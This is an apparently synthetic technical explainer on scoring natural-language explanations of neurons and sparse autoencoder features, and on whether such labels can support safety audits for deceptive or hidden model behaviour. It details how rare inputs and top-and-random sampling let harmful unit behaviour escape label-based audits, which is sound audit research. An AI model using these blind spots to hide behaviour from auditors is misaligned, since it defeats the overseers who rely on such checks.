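# Whether scored natural-language explanations of model components can support safety audits

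## What a scored explanation of a unit is

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers contain the information the model has extracted from the text. Researchers can print all of them, but several hundred thousand numbers per token are too many to read, so they try to give each one a short label, such as "goes up on verbs of motion". Because a label can be wrong, the usual methods also score how well it predicts the number on text that wasn't used to write the label.

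A safety audit is an investigation of whether a model has hidden or dangerous behaviour, done to inform a decision about the model's use. Labels for a model's internal parts could help where testing the model from the outside may not be enough. When OpenAI announced the first large attempt at automatic labelling in 2023, it said it was motivated by the concern that a model's outputs may not reveal whether the model uses biased shortcuts or engages in deception. If every internal part had a trustworthy label, an auditor could search the labels for something like "text that looks like a test" and check when the matching part becomes active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) also names safety assessments among the possible uses of such labels, provided that somebody verifies them first. How far an auditor can rely on a label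 depends on what is labelled and how the label is scored.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder features

A unit is any component of a network whose activity is a single number for each token or text. The simplest unit is a neuron, one entry in the list of numbers that a layer computes. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. Some of these neurons behave in ways that are easy to describe. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists several from OpenAI's collection: one is active on words for movements of the feet ("danced", "tiptoed"), one on the word "had" only in hypothetical sentences, and one where the next word is likely to be "from".

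Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that each responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. A concept spread across many neurons may still lie along one direction, so one way around the problem is to look at directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a fixed list of weights $v$, of the same length as the full list of numbers $\phi(x)$ at token $x$. The weighted sum $v \cdot \phi(x)$ is one number per token, so it counts as a unit. A neuron is the special case where $v$ has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

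Which directions, though? There are infinitely many. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find useful ones. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, it computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat\phi(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The first equation turns the layer's numbers into $m$ new ones, where $m$ is much larger than the original count, and ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The second rebuilds the original list by adding up fixed directions $d_i$, each multiplied by $f_i(x)$. Training pushes the rebuilt list $\hat\phi(x)$ towards the original while allowing only a few of the $f_i(x)$ to be non-zero at once. Each $f_i$ is a sparse autoencoder feature. One of the autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen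 and colleagues, 2025) has about 131,000 features, and all of the paper's autoencoders have fewer than 60 active at a time.

Because only a few features are active at once, the hope is that each will stand for one concept. This holds for some features more than others. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features with the largest share of the total activity were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. Sparse autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct their input well from few features, so a feature that can be described in words is a welcome side effect when it occurs.

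### Explain, simulate, compare

Most later work builds on the method in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which uses three models. The subject model, here GPT-2 XL, contains the units to be explained. The explainer writes an explanation of a unit, and the simulator predicts the unit's activity from that explanation. OpenAI used GPT-4 as both the explainer and the simulator.

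1. Run the subject model over a large sample of text and record the neuron's activity at every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, put the sample at 60,000 random excerpts from the training data, 64 tokens each.
2. Take the five excerpts that contain the highest activity. Give them to the explainer as a list of tokens with the neuron's activity beside each one, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
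3. Give the simulator the description and some fresh excerpts, this time without the activity. The simulator predicts a value for every token.
4. Compare the predictions with the neuron's real activity on those excerpts.

(Accounts of the first two steps differ a little. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, course notes from the Bau Lab, have 50,000 texts and the top 20 as material for explanations. The logic is the same.)

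The comparison in the last step is a correlation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula from OpenAI's released code, with $a_{st}$ for the real activity at token $t$ of excerpt $s$ and $\hat a_{st}$ for the simulator's prediction:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

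The sums and the averages, marked by bars, cover all tokens from all excerpts together. The result is the simulation score, the first kind of explanation score. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an uninformative prediction.

In this invented example, the first row of the table shows a unit's activity on a five-token sentence. The rows below it show the simulator's predictions from three rival explanations.

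| | She | boiled | the | eggs | slowly | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| "ways of cooking food" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| "anything about cooking" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.92 |
| "names of foods" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |

For the middle explanation, both rows of numbers average 2, so the deviations from the average are (−2, 6, −2, 0, −2) for the real activity and (−2, 4, −2, 2, −2) for the prediction. The products of the paired deviations add up to 36. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the real activity and 32 for the prediction, so the correlation is $36/\sqrt{48 \times 32}$, or 0.92. Doubling every prediction would not change it, because correlation does not depend on scale. The square of the correlation, 0.84, is the share of the unit's variation that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling.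 When this share is measured on text that was not used to write the explanation, it is called the held-out variance explained.

The highest-scoring explanation predicts no activation on "eggs", although the unit is active there. It still scores highest because the correlation depends mostly on large activations, and the large one here is on "boiled". An explanation can therefore miss a unit's weaker responses and lose very little of its score.

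The scoring text is also a small sample. Huang and colleagues describe the score as resting on ten excerpts of 64 tokens each, or 640 tokens in total. Five contain top activations and five are drawn at random. This "top-and-random" set includes top activations because neurons are active so rarely that a handful of purely random excerpts may contain nothing to predict. An input too rare to appear in the ten excerpts has no influence on the score. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same protocol for sparse autoencoder features, with the activity rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The explainer sees five of the 20 most activating fragments, and the scoring uses five other highly activating fragments and five random ones.

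According to Atkinson and Feucht, the OpenAI team's gold standard was to replace the neuron's activity inside the subject model with the simulated values and measure how much the model's outputs change. Because this takes a lot of compute, the team mostly used the correlation between the simulated and real activity, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

The simulation score measures the explanation and the simulator together, which is easy to forget when the score appears next to a label in a database. Chen took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, kept GPT-4's explanations and the scoring text fixed, and changed only the simulator. The mean score was 0.160 with GPT-4's published predictions, 0.197 with Jev (a commercial model that returns probabilities over set answer options) and 0.125 with an open model of 8 billion parameters. Chen adds that Jev's training data are undisclosed and could include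 OpenAI's public release, so its lead over GPT-4 deserves some caution, but this doesn't change the general finding that scores depend on the simulator.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-2 XL

OpenAI ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons and published the explanations with their scores. The results are more than three years old and concern a model that was small even by 2023 standards, but they are still the reference point for what a "good" simulation score is.

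Most of the scores were poor. Pichat and colleagues give the mean as 0.15, and Chen found a similar mean of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons. An explanation that scores 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the neuron's variation on the scoring text. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, meaning that the explanation accounts for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior" in GPT-4's estimation. Huang and colleagues count 1,700 such neurons in the released data, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure and is fewer than 1 neuron in 150. OpenAI also remarked that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had not understood many interesting ones.

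Chen offers a comparison that makes a score of 0.15 look worse than "low but positive". In OpenAI's released files, the five top-activating excerpts come first for every neuron. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every other token, without using the explanation, has a mean score of 0.227 on the 400 neurons and beats GPT-4's simulator on 287 of them. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, which was not given the order of the excerpts, and Chen picked the rule after looking at the data. Still, it shows how much of the available correlation comes from separating strongly activating excerpts from the rest, with no knowledge of individual words.

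Average scores rose slowly as explainers got stronger. Human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, which suggests room for improvement, but according to Pichat and colleagues they scored low too. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the subject model grew. Lee and colleagues later tried simpler ways of showing the excerpts to the explainer, with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator. The new formats helped when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations. With GPT-4 as the explainer, they made no significant difference, and randomly chosen neurons scored around 0.12 in every format.

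Changing the unit made a much bigger difference than any of this. The OpenAI team started with random directions in one layer, then repeatedly had the system explain each direction and adjusted the direction to fit its explanation better. Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.718 for the resulting directions in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The explainer and simulator could therefore produce high scores for suitable units. It is less clear what role the high-scoring directions play in GPT-2 XL, because the procedure selected them for being explainable, and a direction can match a phrase well without affecting what the model does.

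### Summarize and Score

A second family of scores uses no simulator and tests the explanation on text written for the purpose. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, Summarize and Score (SASC), which applies to any function $f$ that takes a text and returns one number. Such functions include a unit in a language model (after averaging its activations over the tokens of the text) and a fitted model of how one spot in a human brain responds to language.

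SASC first collects every distinct three-word phrase in a body of text, feeds each to $f$, and ranks the phrases by response. A helper language model, GPT-3 in the original work, sees 30 phrases picked at random from the top 50 and proposes five candidate explanations. For each candidate the helper then writes 20 sentences, half of them related to the explanation and half not. Call the two groups $Text^+$ and $Text^-$. The score is

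$$\text{explanation score} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(Text^+) - f(Text^-)\big],$$

in units of $\sigma_f$, the standard deviation of $f$'s response over the original body of text. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score. A result of $1\sigma_f$ means that sentences written to fit the explanation raised the unit's average response by one standard deviation over sentences that were not. Singh and colleagues tried it on features from BERT, an older language model, and got a mean of $1.77\sigma_f$. On a set of BERT features for which earlier researchers had written explanations by hand, SASC's own explanations averaged $1.6\sigma_f$ and the human ones $1.0\sigma_f$. In tests on artificial modules with a known description, a higher score did go with a better chance that the explanation was right.

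An explanation can get a high SASC score even if it accounts for only about half of the variance in a unit's response. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on any text about cooking or any text with a legal citation, and 0 on everything else. The two subjects are equally common and together make up 1% of all texts. If the explanation is "cooking", every related sentence gets a response of 1 and every unrelated one gets 0, so the difference is 1. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 0.1, which makes the SASC score about $10\sigma_f$. Yet the explanation accounts for only about half of the unit's variance, because half of the texts that activate the unit are legal ones. The score doesn't reflect this because the test sentences need not include any legal citations. If both subjects were a hundred times rarer, the score would rise to about $100\sigma_f$, while the variance explained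 would still be about half.

A high SASC score is evidence that text fitting the explanation activates the unit, but not that the explanation covers everything that activates it. Among the method's limits, Singh and colleagues list that SASC describes only the inputs with the largest responses and assumes that a concise description exists. The standard deviation in the denominator also complicates comparisons between units, since a unit that is almost always inactive has a tiny $\sigma_f$ and can get a very high score from a mediocre explanation. Variance explained, by contrast, cannot exceed 1 for any unit. However, SASC can test an explanation on text missing from the original sample, which a correlation over stored excerpts cannot do.

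### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring is expensive for sparse autoencoders because it requires a prediction at every token, and a dictionary may have millions of features. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that simulation scoring with a cheap commercial model would cost $4,700 per million features, and that two simpler tests would cost $125. Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, also argue that because a feature is zero almost everywhere, a yes-or-no prediction of whether it is active captures most of its variance.

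In detection scoring, a language model receives the explanation and a mix of whole passages, and predicts whether the unit is active anywhere in each passage. The score is either balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages, or the probability that the model ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the ranking probability.

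In fuzzing, a program marks certain tokens in each passage, and the language model judges whether they are the tokens the explanation describes. Fuzzing uses the same scale as detection, but to score well, an explanation must identify the right tokens as well as the right kind of passage.

EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. The scores are related, but only loosely, and their scales also differ. A simulation score of 0.8 put a GPT-2 XL neuron in the top 1% of OpenAI's collection. A fuzzing score of 0.8 would be below the average of 0.838 that Chen found by recomputing the stored results for 500 randomly drawn sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the GPT-2 family. A SASC score of 0.8 would be less than half the average that Singh and colleagues reported for BERT. An auditor therefore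 can't interpret a score of 0.8 without knowing which method produced it.

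## Stating what the audit needs the explanation to show

An auditor needs to know more than the scoring method, because an explanation can be good in one sense and useless in another. For example, if a database labels a unit "requests for weapons information", an auditor could interpret that label in at least four ways.

| Claim | What it means for this label | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
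| Some X | Requests for weapons information activate the unit more often than other text does | A broad sample of such requests that activates it no more often than other text |
| All X | Every request for weapons information activates the unit | One such request on which the unit is inactive |
| Only X | Nothing else activates the unit | One text of another kind on which the unit is active |
| Causes Y | The unit's activity makes the model do something, such as refuse | An experiment that changes the activity and leaves the refusals as they were |

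The all-X and only-X claims are each easy to satisfy alone. A unit that is active on every text satisfies the all-X claim for weapons requests, even though it is also active on recipes. A unit that is active only on a single question about rifles satisfies the only-X claim. Satisfying both claims is very hard, because together they determine, for every possible text, whether the unit is active.

The causes-Y claim concerns what happens after the unit becomes active, so data on what activates it cannot settle the claim. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Its activity could lead the model to capitalise the next word, or it could be part of a sentence counter. Similarly, a unit active on weapons requests might contribute to a refusal, to a helpful answer, or to nothing visible in the output. "Contribute" can also mean several things. *Understanding AI from the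 Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, separates three questions about a component: whether the behaviour breaks down without it, whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and whether it affects that behaviour in particular. Only experiments that change the unit's activity can answer these questions.

### The if-and-only-if claim

Huang and colleagues combine the all-X and only-X claims in one formal statement. Let $a(q)$ be the unit's activity on a text $q$ (the highest value, if $q$ has several tokens), $E$ the explanation, $S_E$ the set of texts that $E$ describes, and $Q$ the set of texts in the test. The explanation is correct on $Q$ if

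$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S_E \qquad \text{for every } q \in Q .$$

In words, the unit is active if and only if the text belongs to the set that the explanation describes. That set cannot be listed in full, because paraphrases are endless. For the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", it contains both "2001" and "the year before 2002". Huang and colleagues therefore test with a finite part of the set and with texts outside it, such as "pizza". They call the exact membership an important experimental detail.

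The statement can fail in two ways. A Type I error is a text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the unit. A Type II error is a text that activates the unit but doesn't fit the explanation. With invented texts, the weapons unit might behave like this:

| Text | Fits the label? | Unit active? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How would someone make nerve gas at home?" | Yes | Yes | Correct |
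| "Write a scene where a chemist teaches her pupil to make nerve gas." | Yes | No | Type I error |
| "How do I get candle wax out of a carpet?" | No | Yes | Type II error |
| "What should I plant in October?" | No | No | Correct |
| "Which weapons did Roman legionaries carry?" | Depends on the reading | Yes | Correct or Type II error |

Type I errors lower precision, the share of texts fitting the explanation that also activate the unit. Type II errors lower recall, the share of activating texts that fit the explanation. These names treat the explanation as a prediction of the unit's activity. Researchers who treat the unit as a detector of a concept swap them. For example, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, advise checking whether a feature that supposedly represents a concept is inactive on some instances of that concept. They call this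 checking "recall", but in Huang and colleagues' terms it is checking precision.

Both figures hold only for the chosen $Q$. Suppose the auditor tests 100 weapons requests and 100 other texts, and the unit is active on 60 of the requests and 2 of the others. Precision is 0.60 and recall is 60/62, or 0.97. If the auditor instead uses a million other texts, and the unit is again active on 2% of them, precision stays at 0.60 but recall drops to 60/20,060, or 0.003, so almost none of the texts that activate the unit are weapons requests. The 40 requests that didn't activate the unit could also all be of one kind, such as requests written as fiction, and a test set without fiction would then have given a precision of 1.00.

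The formula's threshold of zero treats a barely active unit like a strongly active one, so an auditor who plans to raise an alarm only above some higher level should use that level instead. Huang and colleagues extend the claim to several neurons at once by replacing $a(q)$ with a weighted sum of the neurons' activities plus a constant, which helps if the model spreads a concept over many units.

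### Raising suspicion and clearing a unit

How much of this an auditor needs depends on how the audit will use the label. The least demanding use is to raise suspicion. Suppose a unit labelled "text that looks like a test" becomes active on several evaluation prompts. The some-X claim is enough for this use, because even if the label is wrong about half of what activates the unit, the auditor has found passages worth reading. The auditor can try variations of those passages and move on if they find no evidence of a problem, so a bad label mostly wastes some time.

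Clearing a unit means concluding that it plays no part in the behaviour under investigation and needs no further review. To clear a unit labelled "cooking instructions" in a weapons audit, the auditor needs the only-X claim to hold for every text the model might receive, because a single exception, such as instructions for making explosives, is enough to make the decision wrong. Ten thousand recipes that activate the unit don't support that claim, because they don't show whether other texts activate it too. Even if the unit is active only on recipes, it could still help the model produce a dangerous answer to a request disguised as a recipe.

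Which type of error is dangerous therefore depends on the label. If the label is harmless, the danger lies in Type II errors, where the unit is active on something the label doesn't mention. If the label is alarming, an auditor might treat the unit's inactivity as a sign that all is well, and the danger then lies in Type I errors, where the unit is inactive on something the label covers. Sparse autoencoders are known to produce Type I errors through absorption, which Lan and colleagues list among the field's pitfalls. In absorption, a feature that seems to stand for a general concept is inactive on some instances, typically because a more specific feature is active on them instead. For example, a "weapons" feature might be inactive on nerve gas because nerve gas has its own feature.

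Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that clears a model too early. After some safety training, the team picks the 1,000 sparse autoencoder features most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team does not look at features with harmless-sounding descriptions, which can also influence deception. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but searching the labels and inspecting a shortlist is the obvious way to use a database of labels. If 99.9% of the labels in a dictionary of 131,000 features had no dangerous exceptions, about 131 labels would still have such exceptions, and a search for alarming words would not find those labels.

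Even if every label were perfect, an audit based on them could clear only the labelled features, not the whole model. Barez and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder can miss a mechanism that is present in the model it imitates. They ask researchers to state what fraction of the model's features or computations they examined, and to claim only that they found no deception circuit in that fraction. For labelled units, such a claim might be "none of the 212 units whose labels mention weapons was active on these 5,000 prompts". Another auditor can check this, but it is a much smaller claim than "the model has no hidden weapons behaviour".

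### Labels too vague to test

An auditor can count errors only after deciding which texts fit the explanation, and ordinary language often leaves this unclear. For example, "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues decided that it does, but they add that usage varies with context and that "the explanations often need their own explanations". If a neuron is active on "2001" and "2002" but not on "2000" or "2003", the explanation has a precision of 0.50 with the endpoints included and 1.00 with them excluded.

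Years are an easy case, because anyone can list both readings and test each one. Another of OpenAI's explanations, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", is harder. A defender of the explanation can point to "sentence-ending punctuation" if the neuron is active on question marks, and to "specifically periods" if it is not. The phrase "related to", which Huang and colleagues found in more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations, allows a similar choice of readings. In general, a defender can excuse Type II errors with a wide reading and Type I errors with a narrow one, so a person who may choose the reading after seeing the unit's activity never has to admit an error.

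The explanation "requests for weapons information" is ambiguous. It might or might not cover a question about Roman legionaries' weapons, a question about gun licences, or a novelist's request for help writing a plausible murder. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets. That makes sense for measuring a labelling method but less sense for an audit, because people who want forbidden information have good reason to ask for it in borderline terms.

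Explainers also tend to produce descriptions that are too broad. In their contribution notes, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao of the OpenAI team with first noticing this problem in their explanations. When Singh and colleagues tested their method on artificial modules with known descriptions, its failures included answering "language" when the correct description was "ungrammatical", and "negative language and criticism" when it was "derogatory".

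Vague labels are still a problem in 2026. The filtering prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for labelling sparse autoencoder features, includes an instruction to be conservative about explanations such as "things", "terms" and "important words". In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer is prompted to be specific, but not so specific that most of the examples no longer match. This is sensible for covering the examples, but it gives the explainer a reason to widen the label when they have little in common. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small random sample of labels for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One is "references to specific tech products and their features", which doesn't identify the products.

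Huang and colleagues suggest restricting explainers to a less ambiguous fragment of English, or replacing English with a programming language. They already did something like this for explanations about spelling, using a short program to decide whether a string fit the explanation. Nobody can write such a program for "requests for weapons information". But an auditor can write down the rule, and how it applies to a list of borderline cases, before looking at the unit's activity. This at least prevents anyone from changing the interpretation afterwards.

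### What researchers expect

The OpenAI team wrote in 2023 that it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to detect alignment and safety problems before and after deployment. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*, a news article about the release, quotes the team's hope that small, trustworthy assistant models would "scale to a full interpretability audit" or at least teach researchers how to build better auditing methods. The team was especially interested in models that behave well during evaluation but pursue other goals in deployment. It also said there was "a long way to go" before the techniques could reveal behaviours like dishonesty, and that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar text because they only describe a correlation. This caveat matters most when an auditor wants to declare a unit safe, because the auditor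 would expect a hidden behaviour to appear on unfamiliar text.

Singh and colleagues wrote that "trustworthy explanations" could help audit powerful models for undesired behaviour. This use depends on the explanations being trustworthy. Their method recovered the true description of 88% of the artificial modules when it drew its phrases from text on the right subject, but only 67% when the phrases came from another dataset chosen at random. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour is probably closer to the second situation. Singh and colleagues also advise that, if the helper model isn't good enough at its tasks, users should treat the output as candidate explanations for a human to check.

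Huang and colleagues were the most sceptical. They found many errors even among OpenAI's best-scoring explanations and called it "risky" to depend on them for further work. They did accept the explanations for exploring hypotheses, which is close to accepting them for raising suspicion. Their evidence comes from neurons in GPT-2 XL, and they warn against applying the results directly to new architectures.

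More recent statements are also cautious. Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability findings go unused in safety-critical applications because the people responsible cannot certify that the findings are valid. They want the field to build a system for auditing its own claims, and they cite a 2025 warning by Sharkey and colleagues that studies without extensive validation leave much open to subjective interpretation. Barez and colleagues see interpretability as one of several layers of defence, not as a guarantee of safety. Their overview of safety applications includes sparse autoencoders among the promising methods for monitoring a model while it runs. For auditing a model during evaluation, they list behavioural tests, probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) and automated auditing by language models. The two papers share several authors, including Barez and Lan,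 so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that the separability of sparse autoencoder features depends on design choices that may look incidental, and calls for "more cautious interpretation" of individual features. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team aims to understand how models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety". This is a goal for the whole field of research and doesn't commit the team to any view about labels.

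None of these researchers thinks today's scores can clear a model in a safety audit. They disagree more about what it would take. OpenAI expected explanations to improve as the models writing them became more intelligent. Huang and colleagues doubt that English is the right medium and that single neurons are the right thing to explain, and a more intelligent explainer would fix neither problem. Barez and colleagues add that several descriptions can fit the same observations, so the label "borzoi detector" may partly reflect the choices of the person naming the feature. The 2026 prompts still warn against labels like "things", which supports the sceptics, at least on wording. This evidence is weak because a warning doesn't show how often the explainer would have written such a label without it.

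## Reading the score: what it says about rare inputs

To clear a unit, an auditor has to know how much of its activity the label leaves out. A simulation score understates this gap, because the share of the unit's variation that the predictions explain is the square of the score, $r^2$. At the GPT-2 XL average score of about 0.15, the predictions explain about 2% of the variation. Even a score of 0.8, which puts a neuron in the top 1% of OpenAI's collection, leaves 36% unexplained.

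The conversion works only for an ordinary correlation, so squaring a detection score or a SASC score gives a meaningless number. The conversion also assumes that somebody rescales the predictions first, which matters if an auditor wants to use them as they are. In the five-token cooking example, doubling the predictions from "anything about cooking" leaves $r^2$ at 0.84, but the squared errors then add up to 52, which is worse than the 48 from predicting the average for every token.

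The 64% is also a share of the variation in the scoring text only. If half of that text was picked for its extreme activity, the share on ordinary text could be quite different.

### How little a rare input adds

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all texts pushes a unit to the level $M$, and that its activity on the remaining texts has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = (1-p)\,\sigma^2 + p(1-p)(M-\mu)^2 \;\approx\; \sigma^2 + p\,(M-\mu)^2 .$$

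The last term is the rare texts' contribution. It grows with the square of how far they shift the unit's activation, but it is also proportional to their frequency, which is tiny.

Suppose a unit's ordinary activity has mean 0 and variance 1, and one text in a million drives it to 10. Those rare texts contribute $0.000001 \times 100 = 0.0001$ to the variance, or about 0.01% of the total, even though each pushes the unit ten standard deviations above its mean.

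A sparse unit can easily have numbers like these. If a unit is at 10 on one text in a hundred, say on recipes, and at 0 on everything else, its variance is 0.99. Now suppose that it is also at 10 on instructions for making explosives, and that one text in a million contains such instructions. The unit meets one of these texts for every 10,000 recipes, which is where the 0.01% comes from. Two labels, each right about one part of the unit's activity, would do as follows if somebody could score them on all text:

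| Label | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| "recipes" | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| "instructions for making explosives" | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A nearly perfect score therefore doesn't show that a unit is safe. The label "recipes" scores close to the maximum, yet the unit also responds to explosives. An auditor who discards low-scoring labels to save time would lose the explosives label, because a correlation of 0.01 would put it near the bottom of any database. Yet that label is true as a some-X claim, and it is the one the auditor needs. A low score doesn't refute an alarming label, but it doesn't support one either, since most labels that score 0.01 are presumably wrong. To find out whether the label is true, the auditor has to test the unit on texts about explosives, which also avoids the sampling problem.

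The research post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, which describes early tests of sparse autoencoder features, includes a milder real example. One feature was explained as "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data", and the explanation scored only 0.38. The feature's listed activity is 4.9 on "$", but also 5.5 on "£" and 3.7 on "€". The explanation is right about dollar signs, but it would probably have scored better if it had mentioned the other currencies. Those currency signs were common enough to show up in the activity data, which can't be expected of a rare input.

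Even when a unit responds strongly to rare texts, those texts usually account for little of its variance. If they make up one text in a million, the unit would have to reach 1,000 standard deviations on them before they accounted for half of its variance. If they make up one in a thousand, a response of ten standard deviations would account for 9%.

An actual sample is even less informative. A sample of 1,000 random texts would probably include none about explosives. The label "recipes" would then score exactly 1, and "instructions for making explosives" would get no score, because correlation is undefined when a prediction never varies.

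A unit that responds only to the rare input, however, has zero variance on ordinary text, so the rare texts supply all of the variance and the right label would score close to 1. But those texts are hard to find. The labelling procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) records activity on 50,000 text fragments and skips any feature whose activity varies within fewer than 20 of them. An input that occurs in one in a million fragments has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of that size. A feature devoted to that input would almost certainly get no label or score, so a search through the labels would not find it.

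### What ten excerpts can catch

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how easily a false prediction gets past the five top and five random excerpts behind an OpenAI score. The neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". On a test set with both years in equal numbers, the explanation has a precision of 0.50. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", where the explanation is right, so the error can only come to light if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share $s$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of that is

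$$1-(1-s)^5 \approx 5s .$$

If $s$ is 0.1%, the chance is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. In the other 199 scorings, an explanation could get a perfect score even if half of what it predicts is wrong.

Years are a slightly poor example because they tend to occur together. A top excerpt containing "2000" may well mention 2001 too, and the formula doesn't account for this. For a label like "requests for weapons information", where the false predictions might be about requests written as fiction, there is less reason to expect co-occurrence to help.

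The top excerpts have an advantage that the formula doesn't show. The procedure selects them from the whole corpus, some 60,000 excerpts. If a rare input is in the corpus and activates the unit more strongly than anything else, it will be among the top excerpts, and the explainer may receive it. But an input that occurs in one in a million excerpts has only about a 6% chance of being in the corpus. And if it activates the unit only as strongly as an average recipe does, it won't be among the top excerpts even if it is in the corpus.

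Huang and colleagues also tested explanations of 300 real neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They calculated an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each explanation. F1 averaged 0.56 and had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so among these explanations a higher simulation score didn't indicate fewer errors. But the simulation scores ranged only from 0.8 to 1, and a range this narrow weakens any correlation. Explanations that score 0.8 may still be more accurate than those that score 0.2.

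### Top-and-random scores and random-only scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether scoring methods penalize false predictions. They took units with a known concept and added random inputs to the concept's labels until the labels covered about twice as many inputs as they should. A usable score should then fall noticeably, which they defined as a drop of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correlation fell for 99.9% of the units when inputs were sampled uniformly, but for only 60.3% with top-and-random sampling.

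Half of the top-and-random sample is inputs that strongly activate the unit, and on those inputs an explanation that is too broad does as well as the correct one. The score then behaves much like recall, which doesn't count false positives. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) raises the same objection to studies in which people check an explanation only against top-activating inputs, and adds that these studies also ignore the unit's weaker responses.

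In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how reliably each method scores correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores near 0, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88 and the top-and-random version 0.66. The top-and-random version used only 50 inputs per unit, so the small sample may explain some of its weakness. Many of the units also came from image models. Still, ordinary correlation did better in both experiments, and the explanation for the gap doesn't depend on the kind of model.

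Detection scoring has a similar weakness. In the check with added labels, balanced accuracy fell for 53.7% of the units and the ranking probability fell for 59.2%. For example, if a unit is active on 1% of texts and its explanation covers those texts plus another 1%, the explanation is correct for every active text and about 99% of the inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.995, although its precision is only 0.50. EleutherAI, which developed detection scoring for sparse autoencoder features, acknowledges the problem and describes a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator that marked "stop" everywhere could still reach a high correlation, and random counterexamples are also a weak test of precision in detection and fuzzing. The problem gets worse as features become sparser and more specific.

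Random text alone would be the better test if there were enough of it, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* acknowledges. But a random sample of 640 tokens will probably miss the strong activations of all but the most common features, so it tends to underestimate the true correlation. The paper's random-only scores were significantly lower than its top-and-random scores, and OpenAI had found the same with neurons.

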